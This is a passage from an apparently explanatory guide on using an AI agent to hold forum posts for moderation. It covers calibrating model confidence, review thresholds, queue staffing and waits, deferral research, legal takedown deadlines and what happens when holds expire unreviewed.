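This arithmetic assumes that p is accurate. If the agent's scores are badly calibrated, a threshold of 5% might correspond to a true probability of 1% or 30%.

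To check, the forum can sort a few weeks of scored posts into bands, draw posts at random from each band, and ask moderators to judge them without seeing the scores. Suppose they find violations in 120 of 200 posts that the agent scored at around 85%. There should have been about 170, so the agent is overconfident by 25 percentage points in that band, though with 200 posts, chance could shift the result by about seven points either way. The sample has to include posts that the agent left alone. Moderators rarely see those normally, and without them nobody would find out if posts scored at 2% were violations one time in ten.

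Researchers often reduce the comparison to one number, the *expected calibration error*. This is the average gap between the agent's scores and the share of posts that are actually harmful, weighted by the number of posts in each score band. On a forum, it can make the scores look more reliable than they are near the threshold, because the few hundred posts there are far outweighed by harmless posts that score close to zero. The owner needs to look at the gap in the bands where the agent decides to hold posts.

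Having a second language model do the judging calls for caution. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model's labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages. The model was labeling answers from AI systems, and forum posts full of slang may well be harder to judge.

Overconfidence seems to be common, and part of it is easy to fix. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected them with *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted on labelled examples. The best number was 2.7 for one model and 9.0 for another, so a raw score of 99% becomes about 85% for the first model and about 62% for the second. With a threshold of 80%, an agent would hold a post with the first corrected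 score but leave up a post with the second. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

A forum can't use Hu's numbers directly, though, because half of the benchmark items are harmful. Suppose that, on such a mixture, exactly 90% of the items a model scores at 90% are harmful. On a forum where only 0.5% of posts are violations, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%, assuming that the violating and permitted posts otherwise resemble those in the benchmark. That is slightly too low for a hold even at h = 20c. Temperature scaling alone can't make this correction, since it leaves a score of 50% at 50%. The forum needs a method that can also shift all the scores up or down, such as *Platt scaling*, and must fit it to its own posts.

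Calibration doesn't measure how well a model can tell a threat from a joke. An agent that gave every post on the invented forum a score of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding which posts to hold. Hu's results show a milder version of this problem. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking but missed 54% of the harmful items.

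### What a language model's confidence is worth

A forum can get a probability from a language model by reading the probability the model gave to the label "violation", as in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, or by asking the model to state its confidence. A stated figure is generated text, like the model's explanations, and may not reflect how often the model has been right.

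Confidence usually refers to the model's verdict, whether that verdict is "permitted" or "violation". "Permitted, 90% confident" therefore means a 10% chance of a violation, which is enough for a hold under the threat rule. Software that compares the 90% directly with the threshold will hide posts the model classified as permitted, and software that checks only the verdict will leave up posts it should hold.

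Studies have reached different conclusions about whether stated confidence or label probabilities are better. Bachar and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence was poorly calibrated and changed with the prompt and the model. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than label probabilities for every model in the main comparison. But label probabilities were better at ranking the model's decisions from most to least reliable, which is what a forum needs when it chooses posts for review. Some providers don't expose label probabilities for their models, GPT-5.4-mini being one example, so a forum using those models has to rely on stated confidence.

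Asking the model to reason step by step may not help either. When Bachar and colleagues tried it, the models became more confident but not better calibrated. Good verdicts also do not guarantee good confidence figures. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports high rates of mistakes made with more than 90% confidence for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison. The paper promotes a rival model of its own, but it is right to single out these errors, because a permitted post with a score of 95% will go on hold under any threshold in this section.

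If a model's own confidence is unreliable, a second, simpler model may be able to learn when to distrust it. Bachar and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in January 2026, using 1,680 English texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For each item, a language model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" if the post lacked context, or "inconclusive definition" if the rule didn't cover the case. A small statistical model then used the answer, the label probabilities and the stated confidence to predict whether the verdict was wrong. Doubtful verdicts went to a person, with a cut-off chosen by cost, following Charles Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning.

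The study compared this with simpler rules, such as sending a post to review when the top label's probability was low or close to the second label's. On the texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, rose from 84% to 93% (guessing scores 50%). Reviews fell from 331 to 148 out of roughly 900 items, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

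The saving is smaller than the study reports. Its cost formula includes the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the avoided loss for every error a reviewer catches, so it counts each catch twice. If each catch is counted once, the reported figures imply a cost of about $123. That is far below the roughly $220 for the best simple rule, but only slightly below the $127 for having no reviews. The result depends heavily on the study's assumption that a review costs 64% as much as an error. Reviews would be much more worthwhile if the errors were missed threats.

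The results on video were mixed. With GPT-4o-mini, the reported cost fell from $37 to $22, but with two of the other eight models it stayed above the cost of trusting every verdict. The video test sets contained only 45 wrong verdicts for each model, and all the tested models are now fairly old. The method also needs hundreds of posts with reliable human labels, which a small forum may not have. Such a forum could still copy the easiest part of the design and let its agent answer "I need to see the thread" or "the rule doesn't say". For the football reply, asking to see the thread would be more useful than giving any percentage.

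### Giving the model the written rules

An owner who gives a language model the written rules can add examples of violating and permitted posts to the prompt, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes. The wording of the prompt affects the scores, and therefore how many posts cross a given threshold.

Short rules seem to make models flag too many posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's policy in stages, from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words with reasons and detailed exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought the models' decisions closer to the human labels. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers took part of the detail from the documentation of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. When they asked two open models to cite the rules behind their decisions,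 each cited only about half of the 177 rules.

The best models did about as well with past decisions as with detailed rules, but using past decisions was slower and cost more. Models built for safety checks did worse. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, flagged 15% of 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations, and about 4% when given Bluesky's policy. Most of the general-purpose models flagged none.

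More text doesn't always improve decisions, however. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with these judgments, and every system did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. When the prompt explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use, the systems that could read it changed their explanations more than their decisions.

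The two studies probably differ because the models lacked different kinds of information. An exception for nude statues helps because the model can see that a picture shows a statue. But a model can't learn from a definition whether the person using a slur belongs to the group it insults. A forum that writes longer rules should therefore expect fewer false flags when the post itself contains the information needed to judge it, and little change when the judgment depends on who is speaking.

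The model also has instructions besides the forum's rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* describes a hierarchy in which the model's developer ranks above the customer. A boxing forum's rules can allow members to promise to knock each other out, but a model whose developer has trained it to be strict about violence may flag those promises anyway. Models also differ in how strict they are. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, flagged too much content as abuse, while others, such as Flan-T5, flagged too little. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor, even if the policy hasn't changed.

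Before relying on a prompt, a forum can run a few hundred labelled posts through it, reword the policy without changing its meaning, and run the posts again. Hu ran a similar test with four models on three benchmarks. Rewording the instruction preserved each model's tendency to flag too much or too little in 11 of 12 cases, but swapping the order of the two answer options, which is irrelevant to moderation, reversed it in four.

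### One threshold, several languages

The same score can mean different things in different languages, and in different dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues review earlier studies in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. One of those studies traced part of the cause to the training labels, after finding that people told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Moderators who don't know the dialect could repeat this mistake when they check calibration, which would make the scores look accurate.

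Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful posts above harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The system scored below the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. The paper's larger claim, that systems judging what a message does would treat languages more equally, is still untested.

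A fixed threshold will hold too many harmless posts in a language whose scores tend to run high, and will leave speakers exposed to harmful posts where scores run low. If the agent still ranks posts in that language well, the forum can fix this by calibrating each language separately. If the ranking is close to guessing, calibration will give nearly every post a probability close to the base rate. On the invented forum that is 0.5%, a tenth of the probability required to hold even a threat. The agent therefore shouldn't hold posts in that language on its own judgment, and the forum needs moderators who read the language.

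A smaller, local system can be a better choice than a large general one. *LionGuard 2* (2025) is a moderation system built for Singapore, where people mix several languages in one sentence. An earlier version outperformed systems based on large language models on such text.

Owners should compare missed violations as well as false flags between languages. Sabadin and colleagues found that comparing only false flags can make a system look fairest in the language it handles worst. A system that can't process a language at all may flag nothing in it, and so produce no false flags.

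### Leaving uncertain posts visible

With a single confidence threshold, the agent holds every post that scores above it and ignores every post that scores below it. With a second, lower threshold, posts that score between the two stay visible but join the review queue.

Take the insult rule, with invented costs. An hour of a hidden permitted post costs 4 units and an hour of a visible insult costs 1, so the threshold for a hold is 80%. A review costs 2 units of a moderator's time and happens after 4 hours, and a post that nobody reviews has readers for 24 hours. For a post with a 50% chance of being a violation, the expected costs are:

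| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the post | 0.5 × 1 × 24 | 12 |
| Holds it for review | 0.5 × 4 × 4 + 2 | 10 |
| Leaves it visible and queues it | 0.5 × 1 × 4 + 2 | 4 |

Queueing is the best option for every post when the agent's confidence is between 10% and 80%. If the forum uses a single cut-off instead, 45% is the best choice. The agent then ignores posts between 10% and 45% that a person should have reviewed, and hides posts between 45% and 80% that could have stayed up while awaiting review.

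Gainsight's bands, by contrast, hide the uncertain posts and require no review of the confident cases. The two-threshold design sends both groups to a moderator and hides only the confident cases while they await review.

How well this design works depends on how reliably the model gives its wrong decisions lower confidence than its right ones. When Hu sent the least confident half of the decisions to people, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo-2-7B's was still 25%, because it was confident in so many of its mistakes. A post that the agent wrongly scores at 2% never reaches the queue, and one that it wrongly scores at 95% still goes on hold.

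The more common problem is volume. If 3% of the invented forum's posts fall between the two thresholds and each takes a minute to review, moderators need 50 hours a day to review them. For severe harm, the calculated lower threshold can fall below the base rate, so moderators would have to read almost every post. In practice, the number of moderators determines the lower threshold, and some models adjust it according to the length of the queue. A full queue also weakens the case for the middle band, because violations in that band stay visible until a moderator reviews them.

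Borderline posts are a different problem, because more reading may not settle them. Majumdar and colleagues took posts on which two models disagreed, and two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. Their agreement scored 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, which is only slightly higher than people usually score on matters of taste. When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision in 40% of cases.

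For posts like these, p is best understood as the share of informed moderators who would call the post a violation. A score of 50% may then be correct, and the outcome of the review will depend on which moderator is on duty. The middle band at least keeps such a post visible until it is reviewed. The forum can have two moderators judge a sample of these posts separately. If they keep disagreeing about the same kind of remark, the forum should rewrite the rule, because moving either threshold won't make them agree.

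## Setting the review deadline and staffing the queue

A mistaken hold does little harm if the post is restored while people are still reading it, so the right review deadline depends on how quickly posts get their views. In January 2023, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan repeatedly checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after a full day (*The Half-Life of a Tweet*, 2023). The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to get half of its first-day views. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets kept getting views for much longer. In a larger sample, views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting.

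These figures describe ordinary tweets better than viral ones, because every tweet counts equally and the median tweet had only seven views after half an hour. Attention also lasts somewhat longer than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, about 95% of tweets get no relevant number of views after 24 hours, but about a third gained more than 10% in views over the next two days.

Videos attract attention for much longer than tweets. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) compares YouTube videos on controversial topics with the tweets about them, and measures half-life in days. The videos rarely stopped attracting views during the 120 days of measurement, whereas attention to the tweets faded much sooner. A six-hour hold could therefore deprive a tweet of most of its readers but have little effect on a video's audience.

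A platform can restore some of the audience a post lost during a hold by treating the post as new on release, putting it at the top of the feed and sending any notifications that the hold suppressed. On a forum, a released reply usually returns to its old place in the thread, where members who have already read past that point won't see it.

Illegal posts that stay up too long are the opposite problem. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) uses data on five platforms from the EU's Digital Services Act transparency database. It concludes that removing illegal content within one day significantly reduces how many people see it, and that removal after 46 days no longer limits its spread. These periods are much longer than a tweet's half-life, probably because people keep sharing material after the original post has lost its audience. The paper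 recommends immediate removal only in obvious cases, because tight deadlines can lower the quality of moderation and restrict free speech.

The owner of the invented forum can calculate half-lives from the forum's own logs instead of using a figure from Twitter. The logs record when each post was read, so the owner can work out how long posts in each section take to get half of a week's views. This might be twenty minutes in a live match thread and several days in a thread about repairing boots. A two-hour review window would then be too long to be useful in the match thread but would work well in the boot thread.

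### How people react to waiting

The best evidence on how contributors respond to delays comes from Wikipedia. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions that had installed FlaggedRevs, which typically publishes edits by trusted users at once and queues edits by newcomers and people without accounts. Until a volunteer approves an edit, readers see the last approved version of the article. In the German edition, users automatically become trusted after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

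For each edition, the researchers compared the twelve months before it switched the system on with the twelve months after, allowing for its existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if someone later reversed it. To put large and small editions on one scale, they measured each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an edition's monthly figures normally vary.

The system filtered out bad edits, reducing the number that readers could see by 1.27 standard deviations overall and by almost 1.8 for edits by people without accounts. But the prospect of review didn't noticeably improve the edits that contributors wrote.

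The effect on participation was small or uncertain. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this drop is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared, about 67% came back to edit within 60 days. FlaggedRevs reduced that return rate by about 2%.

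The study can't show that long waits are harmless. Its comparison of editions could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations or more. It also averages over very different delays. At the time of the paper, the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours in German and more than 13 days in Russian. The researchers didn't test whether slower editions lost more contributors.

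Wikipedia's delays also differ from an AI agent's holds in two ways that probably make Wikipedia's easier to accept. A corrected date in an article is as useful next week as today, which isn't true of a joke about Saturday's match. And FlaggedRevs delays every newcomer's edits, while an agent singles out one member's post as a suspected violation. The study therefore supports a routine wait of a few hours for newcomers' posts in slow-moving sections, but offers much less support for the same wait in a live conversation.

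When the Wikipedia editions turned on FlaggedRevs, it also sent old edits by untrusted users to the queue, so volunteers started with a large backlog. A forum can avoid this by holding only new posts at first.

### How long posts wait

The German edition had 19,994 people with review rights, about eight times as many as the Russian edition's 2,422, but the Russian wait was more than 150 times as long. The editions differ in other ways too, including how many edits they receive. Still, a modest shortage of reviewers can often cause a very long delay.

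The invented forum's loose threshold leads to 948 holds a day, or 39.5 an hour. Suppose a review takes two minutes on average, so that one reviewer can decide 30 posts an hour. A single reviewer would fall behind by 9.5 posts every hour. Two reviewers, working day and night, can decide 60 an hour and are busy for a share ρ = 39.5/60, or 66%, of their time. The standard formula for two reviewers, with an average review time s, is

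mean wait = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

When s is two minutes, a post waits about 1.5 minutes before a reviewer opens it. The formula assumes that posts arrive independently at random and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

The two reviewers are idle for a third of the time, which keeps the wait short. If an owner gave them enough extra work to keep them busy 90% of the time, the mean wait would be 8.5 minutes, and at 95% it would be 18.5 minutes. At 100% the queue would have no stable length.

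Suppose a controversial match doubles the number of holds to 79 an hour. The two reviewers can still decide only 60, so the backlog grows by 19 posts an hour. After eight hours, 152 posts are waiting, and a new one waits about 2.5 hours. If arrivals then return to normal, the reviewers need over seven more hours to clear the backlog. Calling in a third reviewer at the start would have kept the mean wait to about four minutes. An on-call moderator who works a few evenings a month can therefore be more useful than a faster model.

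Real surges are often worse than this calculation predicts, because holds don't arrive independently. One quarrel can produce twenty suspicious replies in ten minutes, and a raid can produce hundreds.

A platform can also have enough reviewers for the day's total and still keep people waiting overnight. Five reviewers on one eight-hour shift can decide 1,200 posts, more than the day's 948. But 632 of the 948 arrive while nobody is working, and the reviewers need almost six hours of the next shift to catch up.

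| Invented staffing | Paid hours a day | Mean wait | Wait that 1% of posts exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, day and night | 48 | 1.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Three reviewers, day and night | 72 | 13 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| Five reviewers, one eight-hour shift | 40 | 7.2 hours | Almost 16 hours |

The single shift uses eight fewer paid hours a day than two reviewers around the clock, but the 498 permitted posts that the agent wrongly holds each day stay hidden for a combined 3,600 hours or so, instead of about 29. If the five reviewers also take weekends off, they can decide only 6,000 of the week's 6,636 held posts, so the backlog grows every week.

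The mean wait is a poor basis for a deadline, even when reviewers work around the clock. For example, in a month with two reviewers in which arrivals double for one eight-hour period, about 560 posts wait more than an hour, but the mean wait is only about four minutes. The 95th percentile, the wait that 5% of posts exceed, is also low, at about ten minutes. The 99th percentile does reflect the surge, at about an hour and three quarters.

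The owner should define the deadline by a high percentile, for example "99% of held posts get a decision within one hour", and check it separately for nights, weekends and the busiest day of the month. The time limit should depend on how quickly the forum's posts lose readers. If the owner bases it on what the current staff can manage, the forum will always meet the deadline, even if authors' posts are approved too late to reach their readers.

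An owner who can't afford enough reviewers can hold fewer posts. At the strict threshold, the agent holds 400 posts a day, and one reviewer on duty at all hours could handle them with a mean wait of 2.5 minutes. For threats, where missed violations matter most, it may be better to pay for a second reviewer than to hold fewer posts.

### Choosing which posts get a review

A fixed threshold for sending uncertain, visible posts to review leaves reviewers idle when few posts arrive and overwhelms them during a surge, such as a big sports match. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, work out how the threshold should change with the length of the queue.

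In their model, each post belongs to a type, and the machine can identify only the type. For example, it might detect that a post is a short text with a threatening phrase, but not whether the post is a joke. When a post arrives, the machine leaves it up or takes it down, and may also send it for review. When a reviewer becomes free, the machine selects the next post from the queue. The reviewer then finds out what the post really is and reverses the machine's decision if it was wrong.

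If nobody reviews the post, the platform has to accept the loss from trusting the machine. The machine chooses the less harmful option. With the previous section's p (the chance of a violation), h and c (the hourly harms of a visible violation and a wrongful hold), the expected loss per hour is

r = the smaller of p × h and (1 − p) × c

Over the L hours in which people would read the post, the loss is r × L. This assumes the simple case in which a post is either permitted or a violation, though Lykouris and Weng allow for many degrees of harm. Collecting more data about the type won't eliminate the loss, because posts of the same type differ.

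If a reviewer decides after d hours, the loss is at most r × d. But the post also takes up review time and makes later posts wait longer. To estimate this loss from delay, Lykouris and Weng count Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The platform sends a post to review if

β × r × L ≥ Q

where β is a number that determines how long a queue the platform will tolerate.

Under the insult rule from the previous section, with c = 4, h = 1, L = 24 hours and β = 1 for simplicity, a post with a 50% chance of being an insult has an expected loss of 12, so it goes to review if no more than 12 suspected insults are waiting. A post with a 10% chance has an expected loss of 2.4 and goes to review only if no more than two are waiting. For threats, where h is 80, even a 10% chance gives an expected loss of about 86. Reviewers therefore see all three posts when the queue is short, but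 during a surge they see only the possible threat and perhaps the post with a 50% chance of being an insult.

To choose the next post for review, the machine multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the number reviewers can decide per hour. It then takes the oldest post of the type with the highest result. For example, if ten texts are waiting at 30 decisions an hour (300) and twenty videos at ten an hour (200), reviewers get the oldest text next.

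Lykouris and Weng compare this method with an idealised one that knows the future volume of posts, chooses the best ones for the available reviewers and has no delays within a limited period. They prove that, ignoring factors such as the number of types, the average extra loss grows no faster than the square root of the longest time a post has readers. If posts have readers for 100 times as long, the main part of the bound is ten times as large. They also prove that no fixed deterministic policy can avoid square-root growth in every case.

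Letting the AI decide every post can be much worse than combining AI decisions with human review, and the extra loss grows in proportion to a post's lifetime. Sending every post to human reviewers can also be much worse. If one post arrives every minute and reviewers decide one every two minutes, the queue keeps growing, and eventually reviewers reach each post only after people have stopped reading it.

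In simulations with two types of post, where the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, the method's extra loss stayed close to zero. It did better than a policy that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers but ignored the actual queue. However, the posts were artificial, and the simulations used the same assumptions as the theory.

The strongest assumption is that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they are wrong about one post in ten, whatever the machine's score, and that both kinds of error do equal harm. Leaving up a post that the machine scores at 5% is wrong 5% of the time, while a reviewer's decision on it is wrong 10% of the time. Sending that post to review makes the outcome worse and lengthens the queue. Review is worthwhile only where reviewers make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the machine, which a forum has to measure.

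The model also assumes that a post does the same harm in every hour of its lifespan, and that the platform knows how long that lifespan will be. The Twitter figures suggest that the early hours matter much more. If so, a prompt decision makes little difference for a post that has already waited all night, while a new post may still have most of its audience ahead.

A forum that uses holds has to change the method in one respect. If the queue is too long, the model lets the machine's decision stand without review, and for a hidden post that amounts to automatic removal. The forum can use the rule to choose among visible posts, but it should send every held post to review and reserve enough capacity for them. (What to do if a held post still misses its deadline is a separate choice.)

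### Learning from the posts that people review

Always reviewing posts from the longest queue can leave some types of content unreviewed. Lykouris and Weng give the example of a platform that handles texts well and then starts to receive videos, 95% of them harmful. The queue of doubtful texts is always longer, so reviewers never get to a video, and the machine leaves the videos up because it doesn't learn that most of them are harmful. They propose giving priority to posts of a type the machine still can't classify with confidence, at most one at a time. A forum could similarly reserve a few reviews an hour for posts with new slang, new formats or a language the agent has rarely seen.

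Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the same idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass doubtful ones to experts. The system passes a question on if the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

1 − M / e

where e is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay it causes for later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10. When the queue is short and M is 1, the experts get every question on which the model is less than 90% accurate. When the queue is long and M is 4, they get only those below 60%.

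M rises because total waiting time grows faster than the backlog. If at most one question leaves the queue in each time step, the total waiting time for b questions to clear is proportional to b × (b + 1), so it is almost four times as long for twenty questions as for ten. On the invented forum, this is a good reason to call in the third reviewer early in a surge, before a backlog forms.

The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, so the system uses a pessimistic estimate until it has enough expert answers. This sends more questions to the experts early on and keeps the system from accepting a confident but unreliable model's answers simply because nobody has checked them. On medical exam questions, accounting for the queue greatly reduced costs when the experts were slow and made no difference when they cleared every question at once. Saketos and colleagues assume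 that experts are always right, and they didn't test the system on content moderation.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) assume that both people and machines can make mistakes. They prove that if people can take only a fixed share of the tasks, they should take those on which they have the largest advantage over the machine. These aren't necessarily the tasks on which the machine is least certain. For example, a reviewer's time is better spent on the football joke than on a rude remark that reviewers would also disagree about.

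The system subtracts a "shadow price" from each person's or machine's expected accuracy, and this price rises when they have had more than their share of the work. But Wu and colleagues limit only the long-run share of tasks, not how long each task waits. The five reviewers on a single shift could satisfy such a limit while posts waited 16 hours.

### What reviewers should look at first

For visible posts, it makes sense to review the most likely violations first, but a held post should usually get higher priority the less likely it is to break the rules. If the agent is 98% sure that a hidden post breaks the rules, a reviewer will almost certainly confirm the hold, and nothing will change for readers. If the agent is only 50% sure, there is an even chance that the reviewer will restore a permitted post.

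For a held post, another hour of waiting does an expected harm of (1 − p) × c. For a visible one, the expected harm is p × h. Dividing by the time needed for the review gives a sensible order, because a reviewer who can settle ten short posts in the time that one long video takes should usually settle the ten posts first. The following table uses invented figures throughout:

| Post | Chance of violation | Harm of another hour's wait | Review time | Harm per minute of review |
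|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that tonight's match has moved, held as spam | 85% | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 0.5 minutes | 6 |
| Football reply, held as a threat | 50% | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 minute | 2 |
| Possible insult, still visible | 50% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| Obvious advertisement, held as spam | 98% | 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 | 0.5 minutes | 0.16 |
| Long video, held as a threat | 60% | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 20 minutes | 0.08 |

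The match notice comes first even though it is probably spam, because a wrongful hold would be particularly harmful if it lasted until after the match. An urgent threat that may require a call to the police should bypass this order, because the reviewer must do more than decide whether the post stays hidden.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a related way of ordering reviews. They multiplied the estimated chance that an AI system's answer was wrong by the seriousness of the error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divided by the cost of the review. The test used 720 answers, half with deliberate errors, and reviewers could check only 20%.

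Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value each left about 60% of the wrong answers unchecked, close to the minimum possible with so few reviews. But after reviewers made every correction the available evidence allowed, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 72% under the value ranking.

Despite the improvement, the value ranking left more of the serious errors in place, because they were harder to correct, and the review never reached any of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues, who work for the company Tynapse, assigned the scores for seriousness and ease of correction themselves and didn't use human reviewers. The result shows that the order of review matters, but not that their formula would work on a forum.

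The invented forum's order has a similar weakness. The long video stays at the bottom as long as shorter posts keep arriving, and so does a permitted post that the agent wrongly scored at 98%. Each held post therefore needs a time limit, after which it moves to the front of the queue regardless of its score. With a one-hour deadline, moving posts up after 40 minutes would leave reviewers 20 minutes to decide them. This works only if reviewers can keep up overall. Otherwise, most of the queue will eventually pass the time limit and the ranking will stop having any effect.

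### When the law sets the deadline

Some deadlines aren't the owner's to choose. Three laws show how much the details matter:

| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit | Is hiding enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content | The platform receives a removal order from a national authority | One hour | Yes, if nobody in the EU can access the content |
| US Take It Down Act of 2025 | The platform receives a valid request from the person shown in an intimate image, or their representative | 48 hours | Unclear for a temporary hold, because the Act says "remove" |
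| India's IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | The platform receives a court order or a reasoned government notice | Three hours | Yes, the rules allow disabling access |
| The same Indian rules, for intimate images and impersonation | The person concerned, or someone acting for them, complains | Two hours | Yes, the rules allow disabling access |

The EU's one-hour limit leaves almost no time for review, but it applies only after an authority has examined the content and issued an order. An authority that has never sent the platform an order normally has to explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending one. The hour stops running if the order contains obvious errors or lacks necessary information, or if the platform can't comply for a justifiable reason, such as a technical failure.

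The regulation also pushes platforms, less directly, to hide content before reviewing it. An authority can find that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for instance because the platform has received two or more final removal orders within a year. The platform must then take its own measures against such content. The regulation doesn't require automated tools, and it requires human oversight if a platform uses them. But an owner who wants to avoid further orders has a reason to let software hide suspicious posts before any authority sees them.

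Under the Take It Down Act, a platform's deadline starts when a private person submits a removal request. The request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent to its publication. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for these requests, and they must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

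Forty-eight hours is enough for a careful review, and a forum can hide the image as soon as the request arrives and then check it. If the request is valid, the reviewer should turn the hold into a removal before the deadline, because a hold alone may not be enough. If someone has used the procedure against a political cartoon, the reviewer can release it. But the Act protects a platform from claims over material it hid or removed in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and offers no similar protection for a mistaken release. A cautious company will therefore tend to leave doubtful images hidden.

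India's rules give platforms the strongest incentive to hide content before reviewing it. The 2026 amendment cut the time limit for acting on an official order or notice from 36 hours to three, and for acting on a complaint about an intimate image or impersonation from 24 hours to two. The shorter limit applies to private complaints, which no judge or official has checked. A platform that misses the limit risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post. Two hours is a long time for the victim when an intimate image is online, but a moderator may need longer than that to tell a fake account from a parody.

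A forum subject to these laws needs a separate queue for legal demands. In the hypothetical surge, a new post waited 2.5 hours, which would miss both the EU limit and the Indian limit for complaints. Five reviewers on a day shift would miss both limits on most evenings. Software can hide the post when a demand arrives, as long as it first verifies that any order came from an authority, and then alert an on-call moderator. The forum should record these posts separately from the agent's own holds, because a moderator can't release a post against a valid order just because they think the post is permitted.

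*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* points out that such deadlines cover only the time between notice and removal, not the time before anyone reports the post. By the time someone reports a day-old tweet, most of the people who will ever see it have usually seen it already, whether the platform's deadline is two hours or 48.

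## Choosing what happens when nobody reviews in time

Even a well-staffed team misses some review deadlines, for example when a moderator falls ill or a cup final triples the number of holds. Suppose the football reply, "Show up on Saturday and you're dead", has a one-hour review window and nobody opens it. If the forum has no rule for what happens when the window expires, the reply is still pending on Sunday, after the match, and may stay pending indefinitely. To readers it looks the same as a removed reply, even though no moderator decided to remove it.

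The author of a held post may be worse off than if a moderator had removed it, because members can usually appeal a removal, but a pending hold gives them no decision to appeal. The problem won't show up in the forum's overturn rate either, since that rate counts only decisions that someone reviewed.

An expiry rule makes the owner choose the outcome in advance. Besides auto-release and auto-removal, the owner can choose *escalation*, which passes the post to another reviewer with a new deadline, or *release with limited reach*, which shows the post to fewer people. For example, the post might be folded behind a notice or left out of feeds and notifications. The new deadline after an escalation can also pass without a review, so escalation needs one of the other rules as a fallback.

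### Expiry rules in use

The best-documented expiry rule is the one for Meta's general cross-check queue, which any user's post can enter. A separate, list-based queue covers politicians, advertisers and other selected accounts. After software or a reviewer finds a violation, a ranking program selects findings for a second review based on the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, how many people the post may reach and how likely the finding is to be wrong. Unlike a post on hold, a post in this queue stays visible while it waits. In 2022, according to the Oversight Board, a post that no reviewer reached stayed up for two to four days. Meta then carried out its original decision, such as a removal or a warning screen, without further review.

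When reviewers reached a post in this queue, they usually overturned the original decision: about 80% of the time in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. Posts that timed out may have contained fewer mistakes, because the program gave some priority to likely errors. But it gave the most weight to the sensitivity of the topic and the account, so the difference may have been small. The Board thought it highly likely that Meta was enforcing a significant number of false positives in this way.

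If the posts that timed out resembled the reviewed ones, only 20% to 30% of them broke a rule. By the threshold formula, hiding such posts makes sense only if leaving a violation visible for an hour is at least 2.3 to 4 times as bad as wrongly hiding a post for an hour. Meta's time-out was therefore probably too harsh for mild violations, and it came too late for severe ones because a post gets most of its views in the first days.

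Staffing explains much of this. The regional teams had to review listed users' posts first, and those posts never timed out. The teams could spend only the remaining time on the general queue, which is partly why ordinary users' posts timed out.

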